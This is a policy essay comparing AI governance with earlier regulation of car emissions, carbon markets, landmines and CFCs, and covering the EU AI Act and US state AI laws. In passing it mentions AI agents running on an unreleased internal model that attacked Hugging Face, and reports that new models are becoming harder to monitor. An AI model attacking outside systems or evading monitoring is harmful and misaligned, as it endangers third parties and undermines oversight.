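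AI companies have made some progress with checks. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would see more of a company's daily work than the auditors of chemical companies did, and probably as much as an INPO team does. But INPO's reviewers can draw on detailed standards for a well-run plant and decades of operating experience. Evaluators of AI models have no agreed measure of whether a new model is safe, so an INPO-style grade from one to five would be harder to defend and easier for a chief executive to dismiss.

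The lack of penalties is the larger gap. The White House accord has none, and no American agency licenses frontier models or can shut down a developer as the NRC can shut down a reactor. Developers could perhaps punish a company that broke its commitments by refusing to share safety research or security information with it, but antitrust law makes harsher penalties risky.

An accident at one AI company also threatens the others less than an accident at one nuclear plant threatens other operators. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, where governments consider the industry too important to close, so each bank has less reason to police the others. AI currently looks more like banking. OpenAI's competitors kept their right to operate after the attack on Hugging Face, and Bessent has said that the United States cannot pause because China won't. Trout thinks an AI disaster on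 the scale of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, which might give the companies a stronger common interest.

Competition makes self-regulation harder. The utilities had regulated revenues, and most of the biologists of 1974 were not yet trying to profit from their work. AI companies are competing for perhaps the most valuable market in the world, and some of them expect the winner to keep it. They are more likely to manage narrow promises like the moratorium's than a general slowdown. For instance, they could agree not to let agents with hacking skills run on machines with internet access until each company had tested its containment. Each company would give up little by promising this, and there are few enough companies that they would notice most public violations, though not one that stayed inside a company's own data centre.

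## How rules made by some states reached firms and states outside them

A government can close its market to a company that breaks its rules, which no group of companies can do. Its authority normally stops at its borders, but its rules can still have effects outside them. A rule may spread because a company finds it cheaper to make one product for all its customers than two, or because other governments copy the rule. Or the restricted activity may move to places without the rule.

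The same rule can spread to factories abroad in one industry and push production abroad in another. If a country demands cleaner factories, a carmaker may fit the same equipment in all its plants, while a cement company may close its local kiln and import cement. Much depends on whether a company finds it cheaper to comply everywhere, to comply only where required, or to leave.

### How California's car standards spread

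In 1966 California became the first American state to limit pollution from car exhausts. A year later Congress barred states from setting their own standards, but it let California, which had the worst smog, ask the federal government for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore never have to meet more than two sets of rules.

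Eleven states had adopted California's Advanced Clean Trucks rule by June 2025, according to CCJ's *Trump signs resolutions to 'kill' California's emissions waivers* (2025). The rule makes manufacturers sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks.

Carmakers spread the standards further because most of them would rather design one car for the whole country. In 2009 the Obama administration and the carmakers agreed on national limits for greenhouse gases that largely matched California's. When the first Trump administration set out to weaken those limits, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW promised California in 2019 to meet stricter limits nationwide than the administration proposed. The Justice Department investigated the four for possible antitrust violations and dropped the case a few months later. The political scientist David Vogel named this spread of stricter standards the "California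 effect" in 1995.

In 2025 Congress showed how easily the federal government can undo a state's influence beyond its borders. It revoked three waivers that the Environmental Protection Agency had granted California near the end of Joe Biden's presidency. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive* (2025), the waivers covered a phase-out of new petrol cars by 2035, the truck rule and tighter limits on nitrogen oxides. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority block a recent agency rule. Its resolution on petrol cars, *Public Law 119-16* (2025), is one sentence long. The matching rules in other states also lost their legal basis, because those states may copy only standards for which California has a waiver.

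The rules' spread beyond California was part of the motive for the resolutions. When he signed them, Trump objected to "California's attempt to impose a nationwide electric vehicle mandate", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Battle Over California's Vehicle Air Emission Waivers Now in U.S. District Court*. People elsewhere have a reason to fight a rule that changes what they can buy or sell. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) reports that eight days after the signing, the Supreme Court held that several energy businesses had standing to challenge an earlier waiver.

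California and ten other states sued. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they argue that a waiver is not a "rule" and that Congress therefore used a procedure that doesn't apply. Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered officials to write new zero-emission regulations. These may not help much, because the Congressional Review Act bars an agency from approving anything substantially the same without new legislation.

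The states' AI laws don't depend on a federal waiver, but Congress could override them with an ordinary statute. California's experience with car emissions rules suggests that the changes companies have already made last longer than the rules behind them. The cleaner engines of the past half-century could stay on the road even when carmakers no longer had to meet the 2035 target.

### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

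The European Union has had a similar influence on a larger scale. Companies around the world follow many of its rules on privacy, chemicals and food, though no treaty obliges them to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply a European rule elsewhere because it suits them, and *de jure* when foreign governments write similar rules into law.

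Bradford argued that the *de facto* effect needs five conditions. While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied a version of these conditions to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*.

| Condition | Why it matters | Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | A company must lose more by leaving than by complying | Favourable, because the market is large and multinational companies supply much of it |
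| The capacity to regulate | Companies can ignore a rule that nobody is able to enforce | Favourable, because the EU is good at writing and enforcing rules |
| Strict rules | A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too | Favourable, because the EU would probably be stricter than the United States or China |
| An inelastic target | Companies can escape a rule if what it regulates can move | Favourable for some products, because customers would keep buying them at a higher price or lower quality |
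| Indivisibility | Two versions must be more expensive than one | Favourable for some products but not others |

The size of its market gives the EU some power over AI developers. It has about 450 million people, and American developers count on European customers to help pay for training runs and data centres, as The Decoder reports in *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. But a company can often withhold one product and keep selling the rest. In June 2026 Apple said it would not yet offer its new Siri AI in the EU, although Europe accounts for nearly 27 per cent of its sales, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. Europeans can still buy the iPhone without Siri AI, so Apple is risking far less than 27 per cent of its sales.

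The EU has legal powers to regulate AI, but its capacity to use them is less certain. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A regulator that can't check such claims may receive good paperwork from companies that change little in practice.

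Siegmann and Anderljung expected the clearest *de facto* effect for some "high-risk" AI systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They cited an estimate that high-risk products make up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, so the main forecast remains untested. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked.

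Bradford calls a regulatory target inelastic if it can't easily leave the regulator's territory. Investors can move their money abroad to escape a tax, but the EU's 450 million consumers won't move abroad because of its AI rules. The AI Act regulates models offered to Europeans, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its offices or training runs to another country. The Act may not reach a model that a company never offers in Europe. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

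Whether a model is divisible depends on the rule. A developer is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a second training run just for Europe. If European law changes how it chooses training data, tests for dangerous capabilities or protects the weights, users elsewhere probably get the same model with the same precautions. A label on AI-generated pictures is much easier to confine to Europe, because the developer can add it to the finished product based on the user's location. Siegmann and Anderljung drew this distinction using the term "early forking", which means changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two versions in parallel.

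Europe can probably influence how developers train and test the models they sell there, but not how fast they develop new ones. It is hard to tell how much it has already done so. Developers that sell in Europe write safety frameworks that cover their models worldwide, but Anthropic published its first one in 2023, before the EU AI Act became law.

Foreign governments have copied some of the Act's ideas. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk one. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act, because China had often borrowed from European laws. They also noted that China was already writing its own AI rules, which left less for it to copy.

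### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots and agents. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

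These duties are fairly general, so 13 independent experts drew up a code of practice on how to fulfil them. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and 21 organisations had signed the whole code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The main developers took different positions on the code from those they took at the White House two or three weeks later.

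| Developer | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers | Not on the list | Did not sign |

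Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI approved of the part on safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

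A company that refuses the code is still subject to the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the company must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta must do this for everything the Act requires of it, and xAI for its duties on transparency and copyright. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that stay out lose the legal certainty that signatories have. Signatories also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

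This makes the code much better at dealing with outsiders than an ordinary pledge. A company that doesn't join the White House accord avoids its commitments altogether, but one that doesn't sign the code still has a legal duty and only gives up the easiest way to meet it. It may even face more questions than its competitors, and it can't gain a commercial advantage by refusing unless the EU fails to enforce the law.

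The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, more than 20 times the highest penalty in the version of New York's RAISE Act that Salib defended.

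The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

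In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab found 39 public summaries in early August and judged that about 20 more models should have had one. So roughly two-thirds of the models that needed a summary had one when enforcement began, which is an early indication of how well companies comply. Anyone in the world can read the summaries, so people outside Europe can benefit from them too.

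In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This is a real achievement for the aim of informing governments, because a European regulator can question American companies about accidents in their own test environments and fine them for misleading answers.

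It is less clear that the EU would go further. The open letter called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary. Removing a leading model would hurt the European businesses that use it, and might provoke the US government, which had already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. A fine or a ban would also do little to deter a Chinese developer that gives its weights away and earns almost nothing in Europe. European users who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

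Besides relying on its market, the EU has sought a global agreement on AI, and it renewed that push after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

Developers can also respond to European law by keeping a model out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies withheld 11 per cent of these from the EU or released them there later than in the United States. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent for the EU and 15 per cent for the UK.

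Most of these delays had little to do with AI safety rules. GovAI's researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases they found to regulation, mainly data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and nobody could yet enforce them. The researchers warned that enforcement might create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026).

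Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so strict wording alone doesn't explain why some AI models are released in Britain but withheld from the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to European regulators' slowness in explaining how the law applied to language models. In 2024, for instance, Meta withheld an image-processing version of Llama from the EU but released it in Britain, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. A government that wants strict rules can therefore reduce the risk of losing models by quickly telling companies what the rules mean.

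Some of the best-known delays concern competition law. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Apple held back Apple Intelligence because of the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open parts of their systems to rivals. Apple later cited the same law for withholding Siri AI. It had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, and the European Commission refused, saying nothing in the law prevented a launch. Each side has an interest in blaming the other, so neither account proves how much the law required.

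Delays had become rarer by 2026. GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of the year, although developers gave a few specialised models only to selected organisations. Even when delays were at their worst, Europeans rarely went without the best model for long. The worst case was a 71-day wait for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use the model from the first day.

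These figures suggest that companies usually prefer complying with European rules to leaving the market. But when a company withholds a model from Europe, European rules don't affect how that model behaves elsewhere. This matters little for a privacy law, which aims to protect Europeans, but a great deal for a rule meant to prevent cyberattacks or loss of control, because a dangerous model running in a Texas data centre can still harm Europeans.

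In June 2026 Europeans lost access to leading models because the US government blocked or delayed foreigners' use of the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also had to withdraw its publicly available Fable model. Siegmann and Anderljung had considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU, but they were thinking of rules that spread through trade. The United States could act directly because the developers were within its jurisdiction. A country where developers work can regulate models before they are sold, which the EU cannot do by controlling access to its customers.

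### What carbon markets show about leakage

Economists use the leakage rate to measure how much of a carbon market's effect is offset elsewhere. It is the increase in emissions outside the scheme divided by the reduction inside it. If emissions fall by 100 tonnes inside and rise by 40 tonnes outside, the leakage rate is 40 per cent and total emissions still fall by 60 tonnes. Total emissions rise only if the rate is above 100 per cent.

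The EU's carbon market began in 2005. Power stations and large factories must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the total number of allowances falls over time. In a 2019 study of trade data for European manufacturing, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the scheme had driven heavy industry abroad, as many economists had predicted it would. A later study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, covering more than a thousand multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, found no evidence that those under the scheme had shifted emissions to their operations outside Europe.

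The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a much smaller American scheme covering power stations in the north-eastern states, did shift emissions to places outside it. It began in 2009 with ten states, and New Jersey left in 2011, as Maguire and Munasib note. In 2024 it issued allowances for about 69 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 6 per cent of what the European scheme covered.

Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on electricity generation and transmission to see how power companies responded. Coal-fired generation fell in the member states, while generation from efficient gas plants rose in the states around them. In an earlier version of the study, *Beneficial Leakage* (2015), they roughly estimated that a quarter of the apparent reduction had leaked. The shift still lowered the two regions' combined emissions by a further 1 per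 cent, because the plants outside were cleaner than the ones they replaced.

| | EU carbon market | North-eastern power scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Power stations and heavy industry | Power stations |
| Leakage found afterwards | None that the two studies of industry could detect | About a quarter of the apparent reduction, on the 2015 estimate |
| How production can move | By building or expanding a factory abroad, then shipping the goods | By running an existing plant in the next state for more hours |
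| Help for companies that might leave | Free allowances for exposed industries | None needed to keep a factory open, since power stations are the only target |

The two schemes differ mainly in how easily production can move. A grid operator can replace power from a plant in New York with power from one in Pennsylvania within minutes, without customers noticing. Steelmakers need years and a lot of money to build a mill abroad, and then have to ship heavy goods back. States also trade much more with one another than countries do, so a rule that covers part of a country tends to leak more than one that covers a whole country or bloc.

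The European result is less reassuring than it looks, however, because companies had little reason to move. The EU gave free allowances to industries that might leave, and allowance prices were low for much of the period the studies covered. A much higher price without free allowances might have led companies to move, which is why the EU has started to charge importers for the carbon in some goods.

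Some AI activities are about as easy to move as electricity. A business that buys access to a model over the internet can often switch to another developer's model within days. If a rule made covered models slower or much more expensive to use, many customers would probably switch to developers outside the rule, and their payments would help those developers train their next models. Training is harder to move because it needs scarce chips, a large data centre and experienced staff. But a developer that already has data centres in several countries can choose among them, much as a power company chooses which plant to run.

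The size of the burden also affects whether companies move. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident costs a large developer a tiny share of its budget, so a duty to do either resembles the European scheme at a low price. A limit on training or on the pace of development gives companies a far stronger reason to move. Belrose's warning about laxer countries is therefore more plausible for a pause than for most light-touch rules.

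It also matters who takes over the activity. In the north-eastern scheme, production moved to cleaner plants, so leakage did less damage than one would expect from the amount of electricity that moved. If a rule drove customers from a careful AI developer to an equally careful one, the first company might lose business without the risk rising much. If they left for a developer with far weaker safeguards, even a small shift could cancel the rule's benefit.

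### A mine treaty without the great powers

Some rules spread without a large market to encourage compliance. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans making, using, storing or transferring anti-personnel landmines. Canada had led the negotiations outside the usual disarmament talks, where any major power could have blocked a ban. The treaty had 165 members by early 2025, but Russia and the United States were not among them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

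States outside the treaty changed their behaviour too. More than 50 countries had once produced anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen still did so a quarter of a century later, and legal trade in them almost stopped. The United States, which had used mines in the Gulf War of 1991, hardly used them afterwards. The treaty was not the only cause, since Congress had already banned American exports in 1992. The campaign that produced the treaty, and the stigma it attached to the weapon, probably did as much as the legal text. But the stigma did not stop the Biden administration from agreeing in late 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was itself a member of the treaty.

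The ban on landmines hardly affected Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines said in June 2025 that it had recently met Russian representatives to urge them to stop (ICBL 2025).

The war then led five members to leave the treaty. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and the demining charity MAG gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. Officials told Reuters that Finland and Lithuania planned to start producing mines at home in 2026 (*Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, 2025). Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

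Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argued that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. A commentary on ReliefWeb suggested that the five governments mainly wanted to show they would use every means of defence, and that mines might harm their own citizens more than an enemy. Civilians made up 85 per cent of recorded landmine casualties in 2023. The five governments evidently gave more weight to the danger of being less well armed than an invader.

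Their decision to leave resembles Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. In both cases, a participant gave up a restriction because it feared an outsider that had never accepted the restriction. Members far from Russia didn't have this reason to leave, and about 160 stayed. AI agreements may likewise be stable among developers with no close rival outside the agreement, but fragile among those that have one.

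Mines also suit partial agreements because their harm is largely additive. Each country that doesn't lay them spares its own fields and its neighbours', whatever Russia does. Five withdrawals out of about 165 members leave most of that benefit intact. If the treaty had covered a weakest-link risk, Russia's absence alone could have made it ineffective from the start.

The treaty also made leaving slow and visible. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. Neighbours and campaigners therefore had time to respond before the five departing members could legally lay mines. Anthropic's promise to pause had no notice period, and the version of its policy without that promise took effect on the day the company published it.

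## Whether weak first rules lead to stronger ones

Many people who defend partial measures expect stronger ones to follow. A law that only requires a few companies to publish their safety plans looks more valuable if it makes it easier to pass a law limiting what those companies may do. But it looks harmful if legislators feel they have dealt with AI once they pass it.

### How a first step could help or hinder

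A law that requires incident reports needs an office to receive them. The office hires people who understand the technology, and a later legislature can give it more powers instead of creating a new one. The reports may also reveal dangers that persuade politicians to act. A developer that already has to pay for audits may come to support a law that covers every developer, because it would like its competitors to pay for them too.

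But a first step can also reduce the demand for a second. Voters may assume that the problem is under control, and companies can tell legislators that a stricter law isn't necessary. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, models the contest between activists, companies and regulators. In their model, the government saves administrative costs when companies can regulate themselves, but action comes later.

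A weak law can even block stronger ones. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned of a federal law that would require basic disclosure and stop states from asking for more. They gave the example of facial recognition, where several companies switched from resisting regulation to claiming to support it in 2019, as calls grew for a ban on police use. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that offered optional audits and consultation.

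Brennan and colleagues conclude that weak regulation is as bad as none. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a disclosure law that leaves everyone free to add to it doesn't block stronger rules. Their warning fits laws that bar other legislatures from going further much better than laws that only set a minimum.

### From a convention without targets to a phase-out

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of a weak start that led to a strong rule. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway soon banned most CFC sprays on their own. The European Community capped its CFC production capacity well above what its factories were making.

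Diplomats then tried to agree on common limits and failed, partly because each side proposed the measure it had already taken. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no targets. Its members promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and keep talking. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries would freeze CFC use at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used little got ten more years to comply. Members agreed to ban CFC imports from countries outside the treaty, and later extended the ban to exports and to products such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose most of its market, and its industries would lose a supplier.

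The treaty let its members tighten the limits later. Panels of scientists and engineers would review the evidence at least every four years, and a large enough majority of members could speed up the cuts for gases already listed without every parliament ratifying the change. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere and tied the Antarctic losses to CFCs. In London in June 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within about two years. In 1992 the members moved the deadline from 2000 to 1996.

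It took five years to get from a convention without targets to an agreed phase-out. The convention provided a forum, and the protocol provided reviews and an easy way to tighten the limits. But the ozone hole would have alarmed governments even without the convention, so we can't credit the convention with everything that followed.

Climate diplomacy began in much the same way. A 1992 convention set no binding targets, and a protocol with targets followed in 1997. But global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1992. The two efforts started with similar institutions, so something else must explain much of the difference in their results.

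### Why producers came round, and what AI lacks

The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and spent years opposing limits on them. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. The substitutes were more expensive, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs remained legal.

American producers also feared that they would face tighter rules than their competitors. Regulators, using powers from Congress, had already largely banned the sprays at home, and a lawsuit by an environmental group was pushing the government to decide on further limits. In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry association endorsed international limits. A worldwide rule would restrict European producers too and create a market for substitutes that DuPont could develop. In March 1988, days after the scientific panel's report,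 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Some of this carries over to AI. A few companies build the most capable models, as a few companies made most CFCs, and those under strict rules have the same reason to want their rivals under them. Advanced chips could play the part of the trade ban. But other conditions are missing:

- DuPont had a substitute to sell. Nobody has a safer product that could replace frontier models and earn as much.
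- CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. For OpenAI or Anthropic, frontier models are practically the whole business.
- Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites. Researchers have no comparable measure of how close AI is to a catastrophe.
- American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if nobody else did it. Officials like Bessent believe that restraint by the United States alone would be a disaster.

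The comparison with CFCs seems to fit narrower AI rules better. A developer that sells safe containment for agents, or secure data centres, could profit from a law requiring every developer to use them. Some companies might support such safety requirements, as some supported limits on CFCs, but no company has an obvious commercial reason to support a limit on capabilities.

### Do mild measures displace strong ones?

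Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the complacency argument directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The activists included members of the conservation group Audubon. The researchers described companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then asked participants what they wanted from government. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation.

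The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. People who want voluntary agreements to include everyone therefore face a tradeoff, because wider coverage makes a scheme safer but also makes it a more persuasive argument against a law. Voters are less likely to believe that a pledge has solved the problem if Microsoft and Amazon have declined to sign it.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found something similar in 2019 when the mild measure came from government. They asked people to imagine being policymakers who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only whether to have the tax. Others could also choose a "nudge", which would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. This second group could choose both measures, so picking the nudge didn't require giving up the tax.

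| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge on offer |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, told more about the tax's burden on households | 46% | 38% |
| A new group of 402, also told about the burden | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people offered a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |

The second and third differences are small enough that chance could explain them, but they are in the same direction as the others. People backed the tax less when another measure seemed to deal with the same problem. The pension nudge had no effect, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once.

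Hagmann and his colleagues also found this effect among 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Among those asked about the tax first, 76 per cent supported it, compared with 59 per cent of those asked about the nudge first. In other experiments, asking about the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge.

False hope seems to explain part of the effect. Participants often rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although it would cut emissions much less. In the last experiment, 60 per cent supported the tax after considering the nudge. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose to 72 per cent, and support for the nudge barely changed. An advocate of a weak AI law can therefore reduce the danger of complacency by saying openly how weak it is. The sponsors of the state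 AI laws did roughly this in September 2026, when they said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In two other experimental studies, by contrast, companies' announcements of changes to their own practices sometimes increased public support for laws requiring the same changes, depending on people's politics. One explanation is that a company makes a practice look important and feasible by adopting it.

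Psychologists have also long studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one, known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In an experiment published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those first asked to display a tiny sign on the same subject. But in 1983 Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of such experiments and found mixed results, some of them in the opposite direction. Dickens considers this the most rigorous evidence on the question.

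None of these experiments closely resembles a legislature. The usual explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful. A legislature has no such self-image, and an election can replace many of its members between the first bill and the second. Lobbyists, committee chairs and party leaders also decide much of what reaches a vote.

The findings on complacency carry over somewhat better, because politicians pay attention to voters and activists, and two of the studies included people with experience of government. But the participants gave hypothetical answers within minutes, so the experiments could not capture slower effects, such as an agency gathering evidence for five years or a company gradually deciding it wants its rivals regulated. The research is therefore better at detecting how a weak first step might hinder a strong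 rule than how it might help.

### From voluntary frameworks to state laws

American states have tried the first step. By 2025 most leading developers had voluntarily published frameworks describing how they would handle dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, made this practice a legal requirement, and other states passed or considered similar laws.

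| Bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
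| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits | Became law; audits start in 2028 |
| Utah's HB 286 | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue of at least $500 million | Publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents, let whistleblowers sue | Died in the state senate in 2026 |

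SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, but a company that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still weaken its promises when they become inconvenient, as Dickens expects, but if it changes the framework substantially, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as Anthropic does.

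California's law also includes a small version of Montreal's reviews. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that companies report, and another department must recommend updates to the law's definitions. These officials can only advise, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members could tighten its limits by vote. New York is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee the largest developers, and this office may prove more important than the duties in the first version of New York's law.

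California and New York both began with stronger proposals than the laws they adopted. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and the state later settled for a law that required only disclosure. New York's governor agreed to sign the RAISE Act only after legislators promised changes that brought it closer to California's law, and the maximum penalty fell from $30 million to $3 million, with a limit of $1 million for a first violation. Illinois then required the kind of outside check that California had given up.

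Salib predicted some of this in June 2025, when he argued that a single well-drafted state law would not create a tangle of conflicting rules, because other states could copy it more easily than write their own. New York's amended law and Utah's bill both resemble California's. However, states that copy a law also copy its weaknesses. New York might have kept its higher penalties if California had not already set a lower standard that companies could point to.

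### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians began trying to override, or "preempt", state AI laws before any state had passed one aimed at catastrophic risk. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The White House then tried to do much of this without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that the administration proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March. In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override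 conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, responded to each step by saying that neither the president nor an agency has the power to cancel a state's laws.

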